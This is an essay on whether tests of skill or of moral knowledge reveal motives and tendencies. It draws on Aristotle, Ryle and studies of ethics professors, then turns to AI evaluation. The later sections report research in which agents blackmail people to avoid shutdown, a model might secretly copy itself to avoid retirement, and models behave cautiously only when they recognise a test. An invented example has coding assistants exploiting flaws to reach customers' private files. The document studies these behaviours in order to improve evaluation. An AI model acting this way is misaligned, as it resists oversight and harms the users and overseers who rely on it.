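Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, goes further than Stichter and makes commitment part of expertise itself. Suppose a surgeon makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations and truthfully says she could do them if she really wanted to. Birondo compares her to a man who insists he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to. The surgeon has skill only in what Birondo calls the "anemic" sense. Likewise, if a prosecutor's procedural errors cause a mistrial and let a war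 criminal go free, learning that she made them deliberately doesn't restore anyone's confidence in her.

These are good reasons not to hire either of them, but a test could still miss the problem, as another example shows. Birondo tells a story about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert that is apparently true, though he doesn't vouch for the exact numbers. Dalembert was averaging 8.6 rebounds a game (a rebound is a catch after a missed shot). Before the last game of the season, an assistant coach told him that 18 more would earn him a $50,000 bonus, and he had all 18 by half-time. Birondo counts this motive against Dalembert's expertise in the fuller sense. But a scout who tested him with a bonus on offer would have seen a superb rebounder and been badly wrong about what to expect on an ordinary night. Most tests measure skill in the anemic sense, which Birondo accepts a person can have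 despite bad motives.

Commitment to a practice also falls well short of virtue. Birondo allows that drug cartel hitmen could have expertise even in the fuller sense. Stichter imagines a tennis player who stops to help at a car crash on her way to a match, knowing she will miss the match. She has judged correctly that saving lives matters more than tennis, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. He concludes that practical wisdom includes judging which ends are worth pursuing, and that ordinary skills do not require this.

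Virtue needs some of the abilities that tests can measure. Stichter borrows the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's example of a river carrying a child away. A well-meaning person jumps in and can't catch up, but a wiser one first runs along the bank to get ahead of the child. A generous person similarly has to notice what other people need. A psychopath may notice it equally well and use it to exploit them, so passing a test of this ability is only weak evidence of generosity. Failing it badly would be more informative, because someone who can't tell what people need will often fail to help them even when she wants to.

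### The retired doctor

Dougherty thinks Stichter is right to bring in commitment, but wrong to suppose that everyone with a skill is open to criticism for lacking it. The examples are misleading because they are about working doctors. A retired doctor may still know how to treat patients, but nobody calls her a bad doctor for spending the day in her garden, because the demand that she treat patients came with her job and ended when she retired. Dougherty adds that a person can be open to criticism for lacking commitment without having any, as when others fairly blame someone for not caring about tennis.

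Dougherty therefore argues that defenders of the comparison should compare a virtuous person with someone who occupies a role well. A good doctor has medical skill and reliably uses it to treat patients. In at least some roles, the best people also care about the work for its own sake. Dougherty asks us to imagine Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and then saying that she doesn't care about tennis and only played for the prize money. Her serve would be no worse, but she would be less than ideal as a tennis player. On this account, deliberate mistakes do count against people. An archer who misses on purpose in a competition is still a good shot, but he is not being a good competitor.

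Stichter cites research suggesting that maintaining a skill takes as much effort as acquiring it, so he could reply that the retired doctor will not stay skilled for long. But the example works even if she stays skilled for only a few months, because during those months she has the skill without the commitment. It is less clear that being human is a role like being a doctor, as Dougherty suggests, since people don't take it up or retire from it. This is a problem for the positive account of virtue, but not for the claim that someone can have a skill without being committed to using it.

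Dougherty answers the objections by adding commitment to skill, which gives no reason to expect a test of skill to detect commitment. Knowing someone's role isn't enough either, because there are bad doctors, and Dougherty also counts "thief" as a role. To find out whether a doctor is committed to her patients, an examiner would have to see how she works over time, including when nobody would notice a shortcut.

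### What years of practice show

A better argument for learning about character from skill starts from how people become skilled. Stichter draws on psychological research, much of it from a 2006 handbook, in which a common estimate is that expertise takes ten years or 10,000 hours. With repetition alone, most people reach an acceptable standard and then stop improving. To get further they need "deliberate practice", in which they choose a particular weakness, work on it, seek feedback, correct their errors and then choose a new goal. They have to do much of this without a coach. Stichter concludes that even talented people don't become experts unless they are strongly motivated for a long time.

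This strengthens the earlier inference that a fine flautist has practised for years, whatever the exact number of hours. She has probably practised in the past few months too, because skills fade. Her playing also suggests that she can stick to a plan and learn from correction, which an employer might reasonably consider when choosing someone for a long, tedious project.

Her playing is weaker evidence of what she wanted. Suppose 100 students begin training as surgeons, 50 mainly to help the sick and 50 mainly to get rich. If 40 from each group become excellent surgeons, an excellent surgeon is equally likely to have had either motive. If only 20 of those who wanted to get rich succeed, the odds are two to one that an excellent surgeon mainly wanted to help. So expertise is evidence of a motive only if people with that motive are more likely to become experts than people without it. In surgery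 the difference may be small, because money and status can keep people working hard. It is probably much larger when becoming an expert means spending twenty years learning to build harpsichords at a loss.

Self-discipline is not a reliable sign of good aims either. Annas observes that large-scale wrongdoing also takes courage and self-control, since people who give in to every fear or temptation are unlikely to achieve much.

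*Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, a commentary on his 2018 book, gives a reason to care about an expert's motives even when her skill is excellent. A doctor moved only by profit is more likely to stop being an expert, or to misuse her expertise, if circumstances change. This seems plausible, but an examiner who knows only her present skill can't make that prediction, because it depends on her motives. Her history might be evidence of those motives. If she kept up her skills through years of poor pay, she probably wanted more than profit.

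The commentary also questions whether people can practise every virtue as they practise the violin. Learning a skill requires fast, clear and accurate feedback. Learner drivers get it and stock pickers don't, and moral life may be more like picking stocks, because people sometimes wait decades to learn whether a decision was right, and sometimes never find out. Courage in battle raises a different problem, because a courageous person doesn't want to be in combat. Someone who seeks out combat to practise courage may instead develop a taste for fighting, and the practice would then be evidence of that taste rather than of courage.

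### Acquiring a skill and having it

Stichter draws a stronger conclusion from the research, that having a skill depends on being motivated to use it. Dougherty replies that this confuses what someone needs to acquire or maintain a skill with what it is to have the skill. Builders may need scaffolding to put up a cathedral, but the scaffolding isn't part of the cathedral.

One way to tell a virtue from a skill is to imagine the motivation disappearing overnight. A concert pianist who wakes up sick of the piano can still play that evening if someone persuades her to. If she gives up practising, her ability will fade over months and years. But a woman who wakes up no longer caring about other people has already stopped being kind. Caring is part of being kind, whereas the pianist's enthusiasm helped her acquire her skill and helps her maintain it.

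Annas holds that a virtue's nature can't be understood independently of the history that produced it. Sunburns are like that, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. If skills are like that too, two people could play equally well even though only one of them has the skill. But the history a skill requires may be minimal. Stichter roughly defines a skill as "a learned or acquired ability to achieve a desired outcome", and a person can learn something without having spent years wanting to learn it.

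He also notes that some achievements don't take commitment. A person can inherit wealth instead of working for it, and some people stay thin only because of a fast metabolism. Stichter thinks expertise is different, because even people with natural talent need a lot of practice. How much a skill reveals about a person's past motivation therefore depends on whether they could have acquired it more easily.

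Suppose two people pass the same advanced French exam, one after ten years of evening classes and the other after growing up in Lyon. The pass is good evidence that the first person is determined but hardly any evidence that the second is, and an examiner who saw only the marks couldn't tell them apart. The flautist whose parents forced her to practise falls somewhere in between, since much of the determination may have been her parents'.

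The model that found 17 of the 20 planted flaws differs even more from the student at evening classes, because it didn't spend years choosing to study computer security. Its developers trained it, so its score is evidence that the training worked, but not that the model ever wanted to be good at finding flaws. The training may also have given it lasting tendencies. Someone could make reasonable guesses about them, but would need to know what the developers had rewarded as well as the score, just as the French examiner would need to know where the candidates grew up.

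## Whether knowing what is right shows that one will do it

An exam on responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a program's makers about a flaw before telling anyone else, tests whether a security engineer knows what she ought to do with her skill. How much her correct answers reveal about how she will act depends on what knowing that something is right involves, and in particular on whether it includes any desire to do it.

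### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says that most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave, which anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They say they often know what is best and can do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates thinks pleasure never overcomes knowledge in this way.

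Socrates begins by arguing that people call a pleasure bad only because it leads to pain later, as drinking may lead to illness, or because it deprives them of other pleasures. Likewise, they call surgery and hard training good only because of the health and other benefits that follow. On this view, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, so Socrates substitutes one for the other. The claim that a man knowingly did something bad because he was overcome by pleasure becomes the claim that he did it because he was overcome by the good, which sounds absurd. The claim can only mean that he accepted a larger evil to get a smaller good. Socrates thinks nobody would do that if he saw their sizes correctly, so the man must have misjudged them. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than they are, just as nearby objects do. Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and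 that an art of measurement would save people from this mistake.

Protagoras was at first unwilling to say that everything pleasant is good, and many readers will share his doubt. The argument also assumes that people always pursue what they judge to be the greater good. A smoker may believe, correctly, that cigarettes do her more harm than good, and light one anyway. Socrates has to say that she misjudges the harm at that moment. Perhaps she does, but his only stated reason for thinking so is the assumption that she would otherwise not have lit it.

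If Socrates is right that people who know what is best do it, anyone who detected this knowledge in a person could predict what the person would do. But a written exam might not detect it. Socrates says that appearances make people keep changing their minds, so a man might judge the harms of drinking correctly in the morning, when he takes the exam, and wrongly that night. The exam might also test the wrong subject. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates says that no one willingly goes after evil, by which he means what is bad for the person himself. An embezzler who knows that embezzling is unjust but expects it to make him happy could get full marks on justice.

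### Aristotle on having knowledge without using it

Aristotle thought that Socrates' view plainly conflicted with how people seem to behave. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains weakness of will, or *akrasia*, by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. A man may know that dry food is good for all human beings, and that he is one, but fail to notice that the food in front of him is dry. Anger and appetite can also leave someone like a person who is asleep, mad or drunk, who has knowledge in one sense but can't use it.

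Aristotle adds that talking as if one knows proves nothing. Drunk people can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they don't yet understand. He says knowledge has to become part of a person, which takes time. He compares weak-willed people who say the right things to actors.

Aristotle's classification of characters shows roughly what an exam could detect. Suppose four men have had enough cake and each is offered a third slice. The intemperate man thinks he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him, so he takes the slice and sees nothing wrong with it. The weak-willed man thinks he shouldn't have it but eats it anyway. The self-controlled man wants it but refuses, and the temperate man doesn't want it. If someone had asked all four beforehand whether they should eat a third slice, only the intemperate man would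 have given the wrong answer. So an exam can reveal bad principles, at least in people who answer honestly, but the weak-willed man gets the same mark as the temperate one.

It is even less likely to reveal what Aristotle calls impetuosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that a weak person deliberates, makes a choice and then fails to carry it out, whereas an impetuous person acts on a feeling without deliberating and regrets it later. An exam question makes people deliberate, which the impetuous person usually doesn't do. Aristotle regards both weakness and impetuosity as chronic, so someone's past lapses should be better evidence than her answers. The feeling doesn't have to be strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner, perhaps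 against his principles, but quite calmly.

Aristotle ends up closer to Socrates than he first seemed to be. He concludes that weak-willed people don't fully know, at the time, that they shouldn't be doing what they do. But he thinks feelings can cause this lapse, so a person who knows better before and after acting can still do wrong.

### Ryle on why nobody forgets right from wrong

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this explanation failed. According to *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* (Dougherty, 2020), Ryle took Aristotle to mean that the weak-willed person lacks one further piece of knowledge, such as the fact that this food is dry. Ryle objected in a 1945 lecture that applying a truth takes more than knowing further truths, since a man can be extremely well informed and still be a fool. In that lecture he held that virtue was a kind of know-how. People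 have to be trained in a method rather than told it like a fact, which would explain why lectures don't make anyone good.

By 1958 he had a different view. His paper "On Forgetting the Difference between Right and Wrong" starts with someone who says that he did once learn the difference but has forgotten it. Ryle finds this ridiculous and asks why. If the difference were a body of information, a person could forget it as he might forget a date. If it were a technique, he could get rusty. Ars Docendi's *Understanding Understanding*, a teacher's essay on the paper, asks who ever heard of a refresher course in ethics. (Many companies run one every year, but their staff are usually refreshing their memory of the rules about gifts and expenses.)

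Ryle concludes that learning the difference between right and wrong includes learning to take certain things seriously. Appreciating the difference is "not just a competence to label correctly", as he puts it in a passage quoted in *'An Inculcated Caring'* (2022). He thinks someone who becomes less conscientious has changed as a person, whereas someone who forgets his Latin has only lost some knowledge. A tennis coach can teach a pupil to play without teaching her to enjoy tennis, but on Ryle's view nobody can teach her right from wrong without bringing her to care about the difference.

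Dougherty reports the philosopher McGrath's objection that if caring is only one part of moral knowledge, a person should still be able to forget the other part. A man with dementia, for instance, might still want very much to do right by his family but no longer remember what he had promised them. An embezzler who says, "I knew it was wrong, I just didn't care," seems to be telling the truth, but Ryle would have to deny that he had genuine moral knowledge. Ryle wavered over whether to call it knowledge. He called "moral knowledge" a strained phrase in 1949, used it freely in 1958, and concluded in 1972 that virtue was not knowledge.

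An exam tests whether people can label actions correctly, which Ryle thinks is not enough for moral knowledge. On his view, someone who knows right from wrong has some motive to do right, but her exam answers don't show that she knows the difference. Socrates and Aristotle would give an examiner different reasons to be cautious.

### Whether a moral judgement includes a motive

Modern philosophers usually discuss this in terms of judgement instead of knowledge. Suppose a woman concludes that she ought to give a tenth of her income to charity. Motivational internalists think that if she sincerely believes this, she must have some motive to give, though many make exceptions for people who are depressed or irrational. Externalists think that any motive comes from a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Their standard example is the amoralist, who agrees that he ought to give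 and understands the reasons as well as anyone, but has no motive to give.

Internalists often reply that the amoralist is only reporting what other people call right, and isn't making a moral judgement himself. Michael Smith, who defends a form of internalism, compares him to someone blind from birth who applies colour words correctly because a machine lets her feel how surfaces reflect light. She could get every answer right on a test of colour names, but it is doubtful whether she means by "red" what sighted people mean. Externalists answer that the amoralist seems to agree with everyone else about what is right, and to differ only in not caring about it.

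An examiner doesn't need to settle this dispute. If the internalists are right, a correct answer is evidence of a motive only when it is sincere, and the exam doesn't test sincerity. Even a sincere answer shows only that the woman has some motive to give, and she may want a new car more. If the externalists are right, the examiner needs separate evidence that she wants to do what is right. It is often reasonable to assume that people want this to some extent. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for a language model, which could have learned from human writing how people use moral words without acquiring whatever makes most people care. Training may have made the model likely to act on the judgements it states, but a model without that tendency could give the same answers.

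### How ethics professors behave

These arguments don't settle how often people's conduct matches their moral views. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust approached the question by studying professors who specialise in ethics. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) lists 18 measures. Most compare ethicists with philosophers in other fields, and some also include professors outside philosophy.

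For one of them, they sent professors more than 3,000 emails that looked as though undergraduates had written them. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and professors in other departments 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Voting records from five American states showed an average of 1.1 votes a year for all three groups. At philosophy conferences, 17% of the audience at ethics sessions left their cups behind, compared with 18% at other sessions. Among fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others. (Students may have taken many of them.)

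Some of the other measures came from a survey that Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, sent to 980 professors in 2009, of whom 573 replied. It asked them to rate actions from very morally bad to very morally good, and later asked what they did themselves. Opinions differed most about meat and charity. Among ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. Schwitzgebel calls this sort of behavior "cheeseburger ethics", according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019). However, more ethicists than others said that they never ate such meat.

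Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures, weighted equally, and found that ethicists broke the norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. When they instead pooled all the individual observations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them.

Several of the norms are debatable, including the supposed duty to join a professional society. The researchers chose behaviour that was easy to count, and they concede that ethicists might be better at things they didn't measure, such as speaking gently to their children. They also assume that ethicists think more about practical moral questions than their colleagues do but are otherwise similar. If people with worse than average habits are drawn to ethics and then improve, their improvement would not appear in these figures.

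All the studies up to 2014 came from the same research group. Schönegger and Wagner later repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and again found ethicists behaving no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, since ethicists both held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

Even professors who aren't ethicists nearly all know that it is wrong to ignore students, so comparing them with ethicists doesn't tell us how someone who didn't know right from wrong would behave. A more relevant finding is that, within each group, professors with stricter views behaved slightly better than those with laxer ones. The overall correlation between attitude and behaviour was .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for non-philosophers. If half of a group held the stricter view and half behaved well, a correlation of .20 would mean that 60% of those with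 the stricter view behaved well, compared with 40% of the others.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. Among professors outside philosophy, views about voting had almost no correlation with whether official records showed they had voted (.01), but views about how much to give to charity correlated fairly strongly with how much they said they had given (.62). The charity correlation may be too high, because the professors reported both their views and their giving, and may have wanted to seem consistent. Self-reports did differ from conduct in the email study, where professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered an average of 64.3% of the ones the researchers sent (BioEdge, 2025). Spam filters may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

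### Asking a language model what it would do

Researchers often give language models similar surveys. They describe a situation, ask the model to judge an action or choose what it would do, and treat the answers as a measure of its values or safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence of what the same model will do as an agent. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and turns its text into actions.

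Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote a question in which the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. To choose correctly, a model needs to know little more than what a babysitter's job is. They accept that moral questionnaires may measure how well a model predicts human ethical judgements. That would make the questionnaires a kind of capability evaluation, and a high score would need the same caution as a score of 17 out of 20 for finding planted flaws.

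They identify four ways in which an agent's situation differs from a questionnaire: what the model receives, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information. They illustrate the first with two versions of one story. In the questionnaire, the model is told that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it has the chance to copy itself secretly, and is asked whether it will. In the agent's version, the model receives messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about a software upgrade and a list of files, and nobody asks it anything. It would have to work out that the upgrade means its own replacement and that the files give it a way to prevent this.

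The questionnaire's wording makes it much easier for the model to recognise that an act is wrong. In Aristotle's example, a man knows that dry food is good for him but doesn't notice that this food is dry. A model might similarly condemn secret copying when a question names it, but fail to recognise it in a routine-looking file command.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without any change in meaning. If a model answers one wording by saying it would copy itself and another by saying it wouldn't, at least one answer must be wrong as a prediction. Some of their other evidence is less relevant, such as a scaffold that raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds can greatly increase what a model can do, but a model can become more capable without any change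 in what it is inclined to do.

Studies that test the same model in conversation and as an agent are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a trick prompt to get round their training. Kumar and colleagues found something similar for agents that use a web browser. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training based on human feedback. Afterwards it behaved well in conversational tests, which resembled its training, but not when it worked on tasks as an agent.

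Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite Lynch and colleagues, who tested agents from the leading developers in 2025. Although the users' requests were harmless, the agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. These tests measured only conduct. To find a gap between what models say and what they do, researchers would also have to ask the same models beforehand whether they would blackmail anyone. The refusal studies don't quite do this either, since refusing a request in conversation is already a kind of conduct, not a prediction about what one would do elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that it is still unclear how much models and agents generally differ.

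### When stated answers are worth having

Weak evidence can still be useful, as the professors' correlations suggest. If an employer had to choose 100 people from 1,000 applicants and knew only their moral views, she would probably do a little better using those views than choosing at random, provided that the applicants didn't know what she was looking for.

Bad answers are more informative than good ones. A model that repeatedly chooses to endanger a child, however the question is worded, has either misunderstood the situation or understood it and chosen badly, and both are reasons not to let it babysit. A good answer has more possible explanations, including a wish to please the examiner.

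Some evidence also suggests that stated principles can affect what a model does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before responding. Models trained this way resisted trick prompts better and acted covertly much less often. The same underlying model answers the questionnaire and makes the agent's decisions, often after written reasoning. If the agent recalls the rule during that reasoning, the rule can affect what it does. This fits Aristotle's distinction well, because the training gets the model to use what it knows. It also suggests that evaluators should check whether an agent consults the rule during a task without being asked about it.

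Psychologists expect a questionnaire about extraversion to correlate with how outgoing people actually are, and evaluators could hold a questionnaire about conduct to the same standard. They might describe 100 situations in which a coding assistant finds a flaw, ask what it would do in each, and then stage 20 of them with real files and tools, making sure the assistant can't tell it is being tested. Suppose it says it would report the flaw in all 100. If it does so in 19 of the 20 staged cases, its answers about the other 80 deserve some trust, at least for that scaffold and similar situations. If it reports the flaw in only seven, it knows the right answer but often doesn't act on it.

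## Abilities, tendencies and what a test holds fixed

Philosophers have spent decades studying claims about what a thing would do, mostly with things simpler than software, and they have found several ways that testing an object can give the wrong answer about it.

### The glass and its packing

On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass is disposed to break when struck if, and only if, it would break if someone struck it.

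In one well-known counterexample, someone wraps the glass in thick packing material. The glass would no longer break if struck, but most people would say it is still fragile, which is why it needs the packing. Philosophers call the packing a mask, because it keeps the glass from breaking without making it any tougher.

Another kind of counterexample, called a fink, comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin. He imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live before contact. Anyone who tested the wire by touching it would conclude that it was live, although it is dead whenever nobody is touching it. The device could also work in reverse and make a live wire dead just before each touch.

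Dispositions can also be mimicked. Suppose a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

AI testing has similar cases. A filter that blocks harmful answers masks what the model would otherwise produce. A model that turns cautious whenever it recognises a test is like the live wire that goes dead when touched. A model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics exam mimics mathematical ability.

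In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis observed that bringing two things together can change the dispositions of either. He suggested that a disposition depends on some property inside the object. Roughly, a glass is disposed to break if it has an internal property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break if the glass kept that property long enough. This gives the right answer about the live wire, which would conduct if it kept its free electrons. It doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break.

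Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, defend the simple account by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. But an identical unpacked glass clearly is disposed to break when struck, and it seems odd that packing a glass should remove that disposition. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, says that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

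Evaluators can already say whether their claim is about the system alone or the system together with what surrounds it, like a glass in its packing. They can then look for anything that might interfere with the test.

### What it is for a language model to try

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a similar account of abilities, in which a person has the ability to do something if, and only if, she would do it if she tried. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) reports that some philosophers conclude that an ability is simply a disposition to act successfully when trying. If they are right, a capability test does reveal a disposition, but one that is conditional on trying.

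Harding and Sharadin adapt this account to language models. They assume, for convenience, that models are not agents, so they need a meaning for "try" that doesn't require a will. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task.

They illustrate the need for this with Kevin, who is sorting Ming vases from forgeries. He might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, a user might tell a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then ask it for 23 + 34. The model's answer would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the model can add.

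Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether a model is attempting a task by changing the question. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check.

On their full account, a model has a capability if there are some conditions, such as a particular prompt and settings, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Their evaluation procedure therefore discards outputs that weren't attempts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests to find a flaw, tries the other 40, and succeeds in 34 of those. Its raw score is 34%, but its success rate when trying is 85%. If a model rarely tries, they advise caution about any conclusion.

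Knowing that a model tried, in this sense, reveals little about its ends. We can know that an answer was directed at adding two numbers without knowing whether the model was adding them to help the user, to earn approval, or for no further end.

### How a capability test supplies the trying

If we ignore accidental successes, the chance that a system does something is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A capability test is meant to measure the chance of success if the system tries, so the evaluator makes it as likely as possible that the system will try.

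Suppose a model succeeds in 85% of its attempts to break into a computer. If it tries in two of every 100 working sessions, we should expect a break-in in about 1.7 of them, and if it tries in 90, we should expect about 76. The capability score is 85% in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to see how often the model tries when nobody has told it to, but the test was designed to remove variation in how often it tries.

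The simplest way for evaluators to get a model to try a task is to instruct it to. They can also put solved examples in the prompt, which Harding and Sharadin think works partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task instead of another. By contrast, Harding and Sharadin think asking a model to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. Evaluators can also reward success in extra training, or train the model to stop refusing.

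Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training on human feedback mostly leaves a model able to write hate speech but makes it much less likely to try. One of their reasons is that a suitable prompt or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back.

Evaluators sometimes have to do very little to get a model to attempt a task. If the released version of a model breaks into a test computer as soon as someone asks, the result shows both that it can do so and that it tends to comply with that kind of request. The result is directly relevant to misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model does when a customer asks for a login page.

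The effort needed to bring out a capability is also worth recording. A model that attempts a break-in when asked once differs from one that does so only after a week of retraining, even if both eventually score 85%. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed for such retraining might show how hard a capability is to bring out. They also say it makes sense to measure and report a model's propensity to try something when people care how often it will do it.

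### Task demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, put capabilities and propensities into a single formula:

*p*(*v* | π, θ)

The evaluator measures the probability of a behaviour *v*, given the context π and the system's hidden properties θ. The evaluator keeps the system the same, varies the context and records how the probability changes.

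They distinguish two kinds of contextual feature. Task demands make a behaviour harder or easier to carry out; for example, longer numbers are harder to add. Incentives make a behaviour more or less attractive. For a harmful request, incentives might include whether the user offers a moral justification and whether anyone seems to be watching. They define a capability as a disposition whose display varies with task demands, and a propensity as one whose display varies with incentives.

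In these terms, a capability test varies the demands of a task while keeping the incentive to do it high. To study what a system chooses to do, the evaluator has to vary the incentives, preferably on tasks the system can easily do.

Voudouris and colleagues recommend four steps, which an evaluator could apply to a coding assistant as follows.

1. Define what is being measured. It might be the bare model, or the model together with its instructions, tools and filters. Voudouris and colleagues use the fragile glass here too, and warn against confusing the glass with the glass in its protective box.
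2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context cause the behaviour. Perhaps the assistant is more likely to misuse a flaw when it can't finish its job any other way.
3. Find a way to measure those features before running the test. If "hard flaw" just means a flaw that the assistant failed to find, it is circular to explain the failure by the difficulty.
4. Vary the features systematically, repeat each case many times, and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

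The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary. For arithmetic, it might show that a model is reliable on problems of up to six steps but quickly gets worse beyond that. A propensity can be too strong or too weak, so its curve may need a different shape, such as the "bilogistic" one in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

Their example of a propensity shows how easily the first steps can go wrong. They set out to measure honesty, but they propose to count how often the system gives advice it isn't allowed to give. A system could refuse all such requests and still lie about its reasons, or give the forbidden advice while being completely honest.

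Voudouris and colleagues also hope that evaluators can use curves from harmless tasks to estimate what a system would do in situations too dangerous to stage. They compare this to estimating a material's strength without breaking it. But engineers can usually rely on tests that broke other samples of the same material. It is much less clear that an AI system's behaviour follows the same curve at low and high stakes, especially if the system can tell them apart. Voudouris and colleagues accept that AI research has no mature theory of which features matter, and say the main scientific challenge is to find features that safe and dangerous tasks share.

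### Averages and worst cases

Most current evaluations do none of this. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with average scores by imagining a language model that gets 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. The score doesn't show whether the model struggles with long calculations, abstract ideas or something else.

They compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips in five marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, then notes whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each person flinches. Five of the eight results are positive, so the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would generally score higher, but the score also depends on which objects happened to be available.

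A review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing. Fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons.

In a related criticism, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability always assumes some theory of what capability is. Taking a simple average means treating every question as equally informative and every mistake as random noise, but language models make systematic mistakes, for example when someone rewords a question.

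More elaborate statistics don't necessarily solve the problem. Item response theory, long used in educational testing, estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. Voudouris and colleagues object that when researchers estimate difficulty only from which systems got a question wrong, they don't learn what made it difficult. The estimates can also shift when researchers add other systems to the comparison, even though no system's capability has changed.

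Researchers usually test for propensities by using prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, a method often called red teaming. Voudouris and colleagues argue that this covers only a tiny set of situations that people have imagined, and can't distinguish a system that misbehaves only under contrived pressure from one that does so readily. They also argue that when studies ask people to attempt something dangerous with an AI system's help, the outcome may depend more on the people than on the system.

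These criticisms are fair, but both methods still have uses. A company that wants a model for problems like those in MATH can reasonably prefer one that scores 90% to one that scores 60%. A single successful provocation disproves the claim that a system would never do something, though it doesn't show how often the system would do it in ordinary use.

### Two systems with the same score

In a hypothetical test, two coding assistants, A and B, work on programs that each contain a flaw they could use to reach a customer's private files. Some flaws are easy to exploit and others are hard. The assistant can finish its job without the files in the weak-incentive sessions but needs them in the strong-incentive sessions.

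When told to break in, systems A and B both succeed 90% of the time with easy flaws and 30% of the time with hard ones. When nobody tells them to, A tries in 2% of sessions regardless of the incentive, while B tries in 2% when the incentive is weak and 80% when it is strong.

**Invented example: break-ins per 1,000 sessions**

| | A or B, told to break in | A, weak incentive | A, strong incentive | B, weak incentive | B, strong incentive |
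|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw | 900 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 720 |
| Hard flaw | 300 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 240 |

The capability test can't distinguish A from B, however many times the evaluator repeats it. Observing their unprompted behavior can't either if the incentive is weak in every session. The difference appears only when the incentive is strong, when B breaks in 40 times as often as A.

An average could hide most of this difference. In 200 sessions with easy flaws, only ten of them with a strong incentive, we would expect about four break-ins from A and eleven from B, with about seven of B's coming from those ten sessions. A red team might miss the difference too, because after a few hundred sessions with easy flaws it would almost certainly have caught each system breaking in at least once.

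The capability results are still useful because they show that B's lower rate with hard flaws needn't be a sign of restraint. B tries just as often with the hard flaws but usually fails.

### Whether abilities and tendencies are independent

Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent". The invented example relies on the stronger assumption that difficulty does not affect how often a system tries and incentives do not affect how well it does, which may not be true of real systems.

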